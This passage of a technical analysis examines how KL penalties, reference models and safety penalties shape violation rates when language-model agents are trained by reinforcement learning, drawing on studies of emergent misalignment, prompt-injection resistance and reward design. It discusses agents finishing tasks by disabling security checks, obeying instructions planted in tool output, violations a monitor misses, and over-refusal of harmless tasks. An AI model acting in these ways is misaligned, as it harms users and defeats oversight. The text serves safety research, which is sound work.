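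(odds under the reference model) · exp( (g − c) / β )

A larger β brings the exponential closer to 1 and the policy closer to the reference model. The table gives the violation rate at the optimum.

| Reference model's violation rate | g − c = 0.5, β = 0.1 | g − c = 0.5, β = 0.5 | g − c = −0.5, β = 0.1 | g − c = −0.5, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.27% | 0.0007% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 73% | 0.67% | 27% |
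| 99% | 99.99% | 99.6% | 40% | 97% |

When the gain g from a violation outweighs the penalty c, a stronger KL pull toward the reference model reduces violations, but it makes them rare only if the reference model is safe. When the penalty already outweighs the gain, a stronger pull increases violations, even with a safe reference. The KL term is therefore most useful against violations that the penalty does not deter, for example because a monitor misses them or the trainer underestimated g.

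We can measure this protection in units of reward. If the reference model violates in a fraction p of its runs, the net gain g − c must reach β·ln((1 − p)/p) before the optimal policy violates half the time. For a reference that violates once in a million runs, this threshold is 1.38 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0138 at β = 0.001. Divergence in the rest of the run doesn't raise the threshold, so longer runs are no better protected. However, a safe reference keeps the KL penalty on clean runs small, which moves the crossover length calculated earlier beyond most realistic runs.

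### Choosing the reference model

Models from the same family can differ greatly in safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve released versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. The rate was 3.0% after supervised training as a chat model and 8.9% after supervised training as a reasoning model. Versions that went through reinforcement learning without that supervised stage ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on the tasks. A strong KL penalty would keep a policy near its reference model's rate.

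Using an earlier task-trained checkpoint as the reference carries an additional risk, because some developers train in stages and use the result of each stage as the reference for the next. If every stage uses the same rewards and reaches its optimum, k stages have the same effect as one stage with β divided by k. For example, if the original reference violates once in a million runs, the net gain from a violation is 0.3 and β is 0.1, one stage raises the violation rate to about one in 50,000, and five stages raise it to 77%. Keeping the original reference for all five stages would hold the rate at about one in 50,000.

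### An anchor against harmful training data

The clearest test of a safe reference model comes from supervised training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied a failure in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such sets, with and without a KL penalty towards the original model. The table gives the share of answers that a second language model judged misaligned.

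| Training data | General questions, no KL | General questions, with KL | Same topic, no KL | Same topic, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by more than 90% on every dataset. It was less effective on questions about the topic of the training data, where the examples directly counteracted it. Each figure comes from one training run.

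A KL penalty can also hinder harmless changes. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra problems in which symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, while training with the KL penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. The original model gives the newly correct answers very little probability, so the penalty is largest where the task requires a change. On questions in Faroese, however, a language the model barely knew, the KL penalty slightly improved accuracy, from 41.6% to 44.6%.

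In a small reinforcement-learning test on school mathematics, GRPO reached 90.7% accuracy without a KL penalty and 87.7% with a β of 0.1. Kaczér and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, so it shows how the penalty affected performance but not whether it reduced misalignment. Their preferred defence was to mix about 5% safe examples into the training data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned low probability. This reduced misalignment on general questions by 94% on average without blocking the algebra task.

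### When the reward has nothing to do with safety

Reinforcement learning may leave safe behaviour alone even with a weak anchor. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analysed training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. Their model divides responses into possible paths. Each path has a fixed probability of being safe, s, and a fixed probability of succeeding at the task. With w for exp(success probability / β), the bound on the change in safety is

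| change in safety | ≤ | Cov(s, w) | / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses. At the exact optimum the two sides are equal, because the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each path by w / E[w].

If safety and success are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and training does not change the safety rate for any β. This is a version of the earlier case in which clean and violating runs earn the same task reward. Independence is plausible for a request to write hate speech, since a mathematics checker would give every response zero reward. It is much less plausible for an agent that can finish its task by disabling a security check. Suppose 1% of the reference model's runs contain a violation and all of those violating runs succeed. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy violates in 2% of runs if half of the clean runs succeed,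 and in 50% of runs if only 1% of the clean runs succeed.

Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for when independence fails, equal to the square root of the χ² divergence from the reference model. That bound reaches 100 percentage points when the χ² divergence is 1, which happens by the time the KL divergence reaches 0.69 nats.

The experiments used five sets of harmful prompts to compare six models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards with the models they started from. They also tested two models trained to imitate worked solutions. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 points after imitation. The next table shows results for the largest set, 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection.

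| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
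| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The average improvement on this set came entirely from the specialised mathematics model, which was very unsafe to begin with. Harmful responses became more common in the other four reinforcement-learning comparisons, and the safest starting model had the largest increase, well beyond sampling error. But on the four smaller prompt sets, that model's rate of harmful responses changed by no more than 2.5 points.

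These results are also weak evidence about the KL term, because Cho and colleagues used a β of only 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. At 0.0001, even a reference that violates once in a million runs gives protection equal to only 0.0014 units of reward. More likely, the changes were small because correct mathematics gave the models no incentive to become harmful. A further explanation is the finding in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model, whereas imitation can end up arbitrarily far away.

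### Reasoning models that became less safe

Latif and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion about reasoning models as a whole. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it came from. The reasoning branch of OLMo 3 also ended up less safe than the chat branch, with an unsafe response rate of 7.6% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 3.9% for the chat branch.

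The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In OLMo 3, the safety gap between the branches was already present after supervised training, and the final reinforcement-learning stage reduced the reasoning branch's unsafe rate from 12.2% to 7.6%. Cho and colleagues also found that imitation was the harmful kind of training in their comparison. The OLMo 3 branches differ in data and objectives, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

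Latif and colleagues then tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer. They rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones helpfully, and added a system prompt with safety instructions during training but not testing.

| Method | Unsafe responses | Correct on 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
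| Evolution strategies with a weight anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |

Evolution strategies try random changes to the model's weights and move towards those that score well. The weight anchor pulls the weights back towards their starting values.

In the GRPO run, the KL penalty pulled towards VibeThinker itself, the unsafe model that training was meant to correct. This could explain the failure, but so could a lack of signal. With the safety prompt in place, many groups of responses may have consisted entirely of refusals, leaving GRPO no differences to learn from. The weight anchor also pulled towards the unsafe starting model, yet the run that used it produced a safer model. Latif and colleagues suggest that the anchor limited random drift from noisy rewards. Each method had only one training run, and GRPO used 1,000 prompts instead of 30, so the table does not isolate the effect of either anchor.

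### A guarantee that ends at 2 nats

A small KL divergence can guarantee a small change in safety. Let κ be the average KL divergence over a whole response. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. Applied to unsafe responses, it gives

| unsafe rate of policy − unsafe rate of reference | ≤ √(κ/2)

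If the total KL divergence over a run is κ = 0.02 nats, the unsafe rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. At κ = 2, the limit is 100 points, so the bound no longer restricts the unsafe rate. A run that diverges by a steady 0.01 nats per token reaches κ = 2 after 200 tokens, and the 228 nats measured on Terminal-Bench is more than 100 times that. Guaranteeing a change of at most one point over a 50,000-token run would require an average divergence of 0.000000004 nats per token.

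A safe reference allows a tighter limit. The divergence in how often runs violate is one part of the total, so with v for the policy's violation rate and p for the reference model's,

κ ≥ v·ln(v/p) + (1 − v)·ln((1 − v)/(1 − p))

The table applies both limits to a reference that violates once in a million runs.

| κ for the whole run | Tokens at 0.01 nats each | Largest change under √(κ/2) | Highest violation rate under the tighter limit |
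|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 10 points | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 points | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 points | 18% |
| 13.8 | 1,380 | No limit | 100% |

The tighter limit lasts about seven times as long but still runs out well before the end of a typical agent run. An agent can pass it without becoming unsafe, because hundreds of nats of divergence could all come from better tool use, without changing how often it makes forbidden choices. For long runs, counting violations in sampled trajectories is far more informative than measuring total divergence.

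Both limits also apply only to the prompts and contexts in which the trainer measured κ. Latif and colleagues make this point about their own GRPO run. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, or roughly 1.5 nats for a typical response of nearly 800 tokens. Taken at face value, that divergence would still have allowed a change of 87 points. But the measurements came from responses written with the safety prompt, which the test left out, so they guarantee nothing about the tested behaviour. An agent's developer faces the same problem when deployment involves tools or tasks that training did not include.

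A divergence measured in one setting can still help predict a model's behaviour in another. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, determined how much of its earlier ability a model lost. This empirical regularity could fail for a rare violation that hardly affects average performance.

### Why safety training can benefit from more divergence

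Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, report a result that seems to favour a weaker KL penalty. They trained Mistral and Qwen models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on other data, such as school mathematics. Models that had moved further from the reference during safety training kept a higher safety score after the fine-tuning.

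Their method, FRPO, prepares a model for later changes by maximising the reward of the worst policy within a given KL distance of the trained one. This leads to the objective

−λ · log E[ exp(−reward/λ) ] − β·KL

where λ controls how much weight low-reward responses get. At λ = 0.2, the value used in the main safety tests, a response that scores 1 lower than another gets about 148 times its weight. A response with a fixed safety penalty of 1 would therefore dominate the update. The KL term limits how far training can search for a policy whose safety survives later changes, and Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a smaller β to the wider search. They compared only settings that preserved helpfulness and the variety of the model's output, so the result does not support removing the penalty.

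The findings seem contradictory because divergence was measured from a different model in each case. During safety training, the reference was the model before that training. Mistral had no built-in safeguards, so the training was meant to move it away from the reference. During later fine-tuning, divergence was measured from the safety-trained model, and the safety score fell as KL divergence grew, in Mistral and in Qwen models of four sizes. The score fell less in larger models. More aggressive fine-tuning increases both divergence and forgetting, so the pattern does not prove that divergence itself makes the model less safe.

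A developer could therefore use a loose KL penalty while teaching an agent to avoid violations, then make the resulting model the reference for task training. But the divergences involved are too large to guarantee safe behaviour. Sabbaghi and colleagues kept divergence near 0.1 nats per token in safety training, which adds up to 50 nats over a 500-token response. Most of their later fine-tuning produced a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, which would exceed 2 nats within 7 to 100 tokens.

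### Ordinary sentences and unsafe plans

A safe reference model may still fail to prevent an unsafe plan made of ordinary sentences. The LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* begins by suggesting that modern training methods might make models less likely to find extreme solutions, such as blowing up a burning building to get someone out quickly, because these methods limit how far each update shifts the probabilities of actions. A reply argues that the KL term works mostly sentence by sentence, so it prevents gibberish but still allows fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant exploitation of the reward.

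The opening post acknowledges that limiting changes in actions is not the same as limiting changes in outcomes. Several of the methods it lists also compare the policy only with its previous version, so small steps can add up over training. The insulin example from Laidlaw and colleagues illustrates this. Once an agent has committed to a plan, the reference model may assign high probability to continuing it, as it did with the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

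The summed KL penalty applies to complete runs, and the policy and the reference model cannot diverge more in their distributions over outcomes than in their distributions over runs. If the reference model reaches an outcome with probability q, a policy that always reaches it must diverge from the reference by at least −ln q nats, even if each sentence looks natural. The KL term therefore constrains plans, but the penalty may not be large enough to prevent unsafe ones.

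If the reference would follow a plan once in a billion runs, a policy that always follows it has a KL divergence of at least 20.7 nats from the reference. At a β of 0.1, the minimum penalty is 2.07, which exceeds the reward for a task worth 1. At a β of 0.001, it is 0.02, and almost any advantage in reward would outweigh it. The whole penalty counts against the token that starts the plan only if the KL term is in the reward.

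Raising β enough to block such plans can also hinder learning. The earlier limit of 10 nats at a β of 0.1, for example, may be too tight for the agent to learn a difficult task. Opryshko and colleagues note that a high enough coefficient trivially reproduces the safe policy, but in their grid-world tests they often found no coefficient that kept the agent safe while allowing real improvement.

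## Safety rewards and KL settings in reported agent training

In five recent projects that trained language models to use tools safely, a clear violation typically reduces the reward by 0.5 to 2 units. Two of the projects report a KL coefficient, and at those values the accumulated KL penalty is unlikely to be the limiting factor for safety. A third trained without a KL penalty, and the other two give no KL settings.

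### How each project rewards safety

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent only if it behaves safely. The reward is the product of two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the response passes two format checks, and the second depends on the situation. To score 1 on a malicious request, the agent must refuse and call no tool. On a sensitive request, such as deleting files, it must ask for confirmation and obey the answer, which the training environment picks at random. On an ordinary request, it only has to make a well-formed tool call, whether or not the task succeeds.

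A violation therefore lowers the reward by 1 if the format is correct and doesn't change it if the response would have failed the format checks anyway. Sha and colleagues write that they compute the reward for each step, but the confirmation rule has to cover both the question and the later action. If every step of a long run earned its own reward, one violation would subtract 1 from a total that grows with the length of the run.

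Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, have the agent attempt each task four times. A judge model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, so each attempt's score lies between 0 and 3. Correct formatting can add as much as 2 more, and long turns reduce the reward.

This method has no explicit c, but it implies one. Suppose k of the four runs contain a violation, and the judge prefers any clean run to any violating run and calls every other pair a tie. The scores are then

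clean run: k + (3 − k)/2

violating run: (k − 1)/2

The gap is 2 whether one, two or three runs violate. With n runs per task, the gap would be n/2, so sampling eight runs instead of four would double the safety penalty relative to the format and length terms.

The judge can score a refusal of a harmless question above an answer to it. In a published example, a user asks about research on sound therapy. The run that read the available research file and answered from it scored highest, at 2.5. A refusal scored 2.0, and two answers that used no files scored lower.

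*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) grades each run on tool use, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness. Most of the checks are simple programs, such as one that looks for a forbidden tool call. Each grade ranges from −1 to 1, and the reward is their weighted average, with weights that depend on the type of task. The table gives the reward lost when a run fails every check in a category instead of passing them all, assuming every category with a weight applies.

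| Type of task | Unsafe tool use | Unhelpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.00 | Not scored |
| Sensitive | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Benign | 0.22 | 1.33 |

Loye and colleagues call this reward dense, but it is dense only in the number of checks, which the trainer combines into one number for the whole run.

An unfinished run scores −0.5 whatever it contains. On a harmful task, a run that fails on tool use and on its response but passes on arguments scores −0.83 if it finishes. An agent with those failures would therefore score 0.33 higher by running out of tokens than by finishing. A refusal can still earn the full score of 1, so this does not change the best policy, but it weakens the penalty for violations in long runs that hit the token limit.

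Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, use a task score U and a safety score S. Ordinary tasks earn U and malicious requests earn S. When a tool's output contains planted instructions that the agent should ignore, the reward is

0.25·U + 0.5·S + 0.25·U·S

If both scores are 0 or 1, the reward is 1 for a safe success, 0.5 for a safe failure and 0.25 for an unsafe success. Following the planted instructions lowers the reward by 0.75 when the agent completes the user's task and by 0.5 when it does not.

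In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides when to look up a list of safety rules. A safe answer to a harmful request earns a reward of 1.5. For a request that only sounds harmful, safety earns 0.5 and helpfulness earns another 1. Each faulty lookup subtracts 0.4, so a safe answer to a harmful request scores −0.1 after four faulty lookups, which is lower than the 0 for an unsafe answer with no faulty lookups. Small penalties per mistake can therefore add up to more than a fixed safety reward over a long trajectory, even without a KL term.

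| Project | Timing of the safety score | KL coefficient and placement | Normalisation | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | Described as each step | Not reported | Across the batch | Not reported |
| Agarwal and colleagues | End of the run | 0.001, in the loss | Within groups of 4 | 20 turns, 5,000-token responses |
| Loye and colleagues | End of the run | Not reported | Within groups of 8 | 4 turns of 1,024 tokens |
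| Mao and colleagues | End of the run | 0.01, in the loss | Within groups of 8, divided by the standard deviation | 512-token responses, turn limit not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Completed answer | No KL penalty | Within groups, divided by the standard deviation | Short dialogues with optional lookups |

Mao and colleagues also do not state the range of their safety score, so the calculations here assume 0 to 1.

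### How many nats equal the safety term

If the penalty for a violation is c, a run's KL penalty equals that amount when its divergence reaches c/β nats. The next table compares this divergence with the 228 nats that Zhu and colleagues measured in successful runs on Terminal-Bench.

| Reward and violation | c | β | Break-even divergence | KL cost of 228 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, clean run against violating run | 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 nats | 0.23 |
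| Mao and colleagues, complying with a malicious request | 1 | 0.01 | 100 nats | 2.28 |
| Mao and colleagues, following planted instructions and completing the task | 0.75 | 0.01 | 75 nats | 2.28 |
| Mao and colleagues, following planted instructions and failing the task | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 nats | 2.28 |

At 0.01 nats per token, an agent would have to write 200,000 tokens to reach 2,000 nats. That is twice what 20 turns allow, even if the 5,000-token limit applies to each turn. A long agent run could pass 75 nats, which takes only 7,500 tokens, or about 15 full-length responses in the set-up of Mao and colleagues.

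The comparison holds only if the trainer sums the log-ratios over the run, subtracts β times the sum from the reward, and applies any later rescaling to both terms equally. Both projects instead put the KL term in the loss. Mao and colleagues also average the KL term over action steps and divide the reward, but not the KL term, by the group's standard deviation.

The safety term is much stronger in actual updates than it appears in the table. Suppose one of eight runs follows planted instructions and all eight complete the task. After group normalisation, the violating run's advantage is 3.02 lower than that of the clean runs, whether the raw penalty is 0.5 or 0.75. With a β of 0.01 and the usual estimators, a token that the policy has made one nat more likely gets a KL contribution of at most 0.01. The safety signal at a forbidden call is therefore about 300 times as large as the KL term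 there.

The length penalty in the reward of Agarwal and colleagues is a more serious competitor. A turn of L tokens loses

max(0, (L − 400)/400)

so each token beyond 400 costs 0.0025. At 0.01 nats per token and a β of 0.001, the KL penalty for a token is 0.00001, or 250 times less. A single turn of 1,200 tokens loses 2, as much as the safety gap between a clean run and a violating one.

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the models Agarwal and colleagues trained, wrote an average of 1,172 tokens per turn on harmless test tasks. A turn of that length would incur a length penalty of 1.93. After training, the average was 262 tokens, which incurs no penalty. Agarwal and colleagues did not run the training without the length penalty, so they cannot say how much of the change it caused or whether it affected safety.

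Length may also matter more as training goes on. In a typical training run, the share of pairs that the judge called a tie rose from about half to three-quarters. When all six pairs in a group tie, every trajectory gets 1.5 for safety, and their rewards differ only through format and length. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, even a slight difference in length produces a full-sized advantage.

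### Safety and task results

The projects used different tests, so the rows below show changes within each project and can't be used to rank the methods. AgentHarm contains harmful requests that take several steps to carry out. InjecAgent and AgentDojo include instructions planted in tool output, but the AgentDojo figures here are for tasks without an attack. Better results are lower for safety figures and higher for task figures.

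| Training run | Safety measure | Before | After | Task measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues, 7B | InjecAgent | 36.8 | 28.3 | BFCL | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Sha and colleagues, 14B | InjecAgent | 12.4 | 3.0 | BFCL | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | AgentHarm | 18 | 9 | Harmless tasks completed | 90 | 84 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Phi-4 | AgentHarm | 6 | 9 | Harmless tasks completed | 78 | 91 |
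| Loye and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Average of four tests | 52.7 | 15.9 | BFCL | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| Loye and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash | Average of four tests | 37.1 | 28.2 | BFCL | 68.4 | 71.0 |
| Mao and colleagues, full method, Qwen3.5-4B | AgentHarm | 56.5 | 12.3 | AgentDojo | 59.8 | 61.9 |
| Mao and colleagues, plain GRPO, Qwen3.5-4B | AgentHarm | 56.5 | 63.8 | AgentDojo | 59.8 | 30.9 |

A high ratio of c to β did not guarantee safer behaviour. Phi-4 had the same reward and β as Qwen2.5-7B, with a break-even point of 2,000 nats, but became less safe. It was very cautious before training, refusing 43% of harmless AgentHarm tasks, and training cut that to 19%. The judge's criteria for appropriate behaviour seem to have moved it towards helpfulness. Results also varied widely between training runs. Six repeats with Qwen2.5-7B ended with harm scores between 3 and 15. They completed 92% of harmless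 tasks on average, so the fall in completion from 90 to 84 in the table is probably noise.

The two rows for Mao and colleagues used the same reward. The full method also gave the agent a safety prompt and a bank of written safety procedures, and first trained the model to use them. Mao and colleagues revised the procedures by studying failed runs. Plain GRPO included none of this and made the agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. On a separate test with a hidden trigger in the agent's planning, attacks succeeded 20% of the time before training, 91% after plain GRPO and 2.5% with the full method.

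Most of the improvement came without reinforcement learning, so a well-chosen penalty does not explain it. Giving the untrained model the written procedures cut its AgentHarm score from 56.5 to 16.8, about 90% of the full method's reduction. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the project's other model, the procedures alone brought the score to 15.2 and the full method brought it to 15.5, although training raised refusals of harmful requests from 23% to 72%.

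Sha and colleagues report near-perfect scores on their own tests, where their 7B model handled 99.9% of malicious requests correctly after training, up from 0.9% before. But the 14B model lost 28 points on BFCL, which does not fit their conclusion that the models became safer without becoming less useful. The reward may be partly responsible, because on ordinary tasks it accepts any well-formed tool call, even a wrong one.

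Loye and colleagues adapted that rule-based reward as a baseline. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced average risk to 24.2, compared with 15.9 for the graded reward, at similar BFCL accuracy. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the rule-based reward collapsed with all three random seeds, and the model repeated itself or stopped calling tools. A KL penalty is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but without the KL settings, we can't tell whether the penalty was absent, too weak or unable to help.

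### Keeping, moving or dropping the KL penalty

Recent agent training uses far smaller KL coefficients than early RLHF. Dai et al. used 0.1 in 2023 for texts of at most 512 tokens, while Zhu et al. and Agarwal et al. used 0.001 for agents. If divergence per token stayed the same, a run of 50,000 tokens at 0.001 would have about the same total KL penalty as 500 tokens at 0.1. The smaller coefficients may therefore already offset much of the growth in length, whether or not anyone chose them for that purpose.

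Some developers keep the KL penalty but change its reference policy. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce research papers, a task that can take 12 hours. Training stops each run at a time limit that rises from stage to stage, and splits the run into overlapping pieces that fit the model's context window. The KL term is in the loss, and its reference is the policy from the previous training iteration. The advantage is the reward minus the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Training with this setup raised the agent's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, by 6.67 points.

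When the reference model is updated along with the policy, the KL term leaves out the divergence accumulated over earlier updates. Log-ratios between successive policies add up, so a policy that ends 228 nats from the original model after 200 equal updates has moved only about 1.1 nats in each one. At a β of 0.001, the KL penalty for the last update is about 0.001, so it will hardly ever outweigh a safety penalty. It also does almost nothing to preserve the original model's safe habits.

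Splitting runs would also complicate a fixed safety penalty. Suppose a run is split into ten overlapping pieces and contains one forbidden call. Subtracting the penalty c from every piece that contains the call applies it once or twice, depending on whether the call falls in an overlap. Subtracting c from all ten pieces penalizes the whole run but multiplies the penalty by ten, and a longer run with more pieces would receive a larger total penalty for the same violation. Liu and colleagues did not have to make this choice because they reward each piece with a judge's score for the reproduced code.

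Other projects train without a KL penalty, including Bai and colleagues for web agents, and Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues for models that run code. With β = 0, no KL penalty accumulates, even over thousands of tokens of unfamiliar text, and the safety penalty c is weighed only against task reward. If a violation gains g in task reward, the best policy never commits it when c is larger than g and always commits it when c is smaller, regardless of how the original model behaved.

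Small errors in the reward can have large effects. Wang and colleagues wanted a model to be selective about looking up rules, so they subtracted 0.1 when it looked up a rule for a request that only sounded harmful. A good answer to such a request earned 1.5. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped looking up rules for those requests altogether.

Two features of the training make this unsurprising. Group normalisation can give a penalty of 0.1 the same effect as one of 10 when the runs otherwise earn the same reward. Without a KL term, no part of the objective preserves a behaviour that no longer increases reward. If the reward had included a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a safety penalty of 0.1 would have reduced the odds of a lookup only to 37% of their original value at the optimum, given equal rewards otherwise. With β = 0.001, a size now common in agent training, the odds would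 have been multiplied by exp(−100), so the KL penalty would not have preserved the behaviour.

A safe original model protects against violations the monitor misses, but this protection also shrinks in proportion to β. Developers lost most of it when they lowered β to 0.001, so lowering β from there to zero loses little more.

Shah and colleagues found that a small KL penalty can stabilize asynchronous training, so removing it can also make training less stable. Models seem to keep their general abilities after short training without the penalty. Wang and colleagues trained three models to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning without a KL term. The second stage changed the models' average scores on mathematics and science tests by less than half a point. The dialogues in that study were short, however, and average scores would not reveal a rare unsafe behavior.

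### What the ablations cannot show

None of the safety comparisons above isolates how run length affects the balance between c and β. Agarwal and colleagues removed the agent's separate safety-reasoning step and changed the judge, but kept the training settings fixed. Mao and colleagues changed the prompts and procedures. Wang and colleagues added the lookup penalty but had no KL term to compare it with.

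Loye and colleagues came closest to varying the size of a safety term when they removed one category of checks at a time. Their safety score fell by 5.7 points without the tool-use checks and by 12 without the response checks. Removing the argument checks raised the safety score by 6.2 points and lowered BFCL accuracy by 3.8. The reward is a weighted average, so removing one category gives the others more weight. For example, removing the argument checks raises the penalty for unsafe tool use on harmful tasks from 1.00 to 1.09. The experiment changes which behaviour earns reward and provides little evidence about how large a penalty has to be.

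Comparing results across projects does not help, because the models, tasks, monitors and KL placements all differ. Mao and colleagues used ten times the β of Agarwal and colleagues and got a larger drop on AgentHarm, but they started from a much less safe model and included written safety procedures in the agent's context.

A useful experiment would vary c, β and run length separately on the same tasks. It would lengthen some runs with routine steps, such as reading more files, and others with more chances to break the rule. With KL in the reward and a penalty applied once per run, the optimal-policy formula predicts that routine steps alone should leave the violation rate unchanged, while enough extra chances should raise it sharply. If routine steps also raised the violation rate, the cause would lie in training itself, for example in noise from the summed log-ratios or in the averaging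 over tokens. Repeating the test with KL in the loss would help distinguish these two causes, because it removes the summed log-ratios from each token's update.
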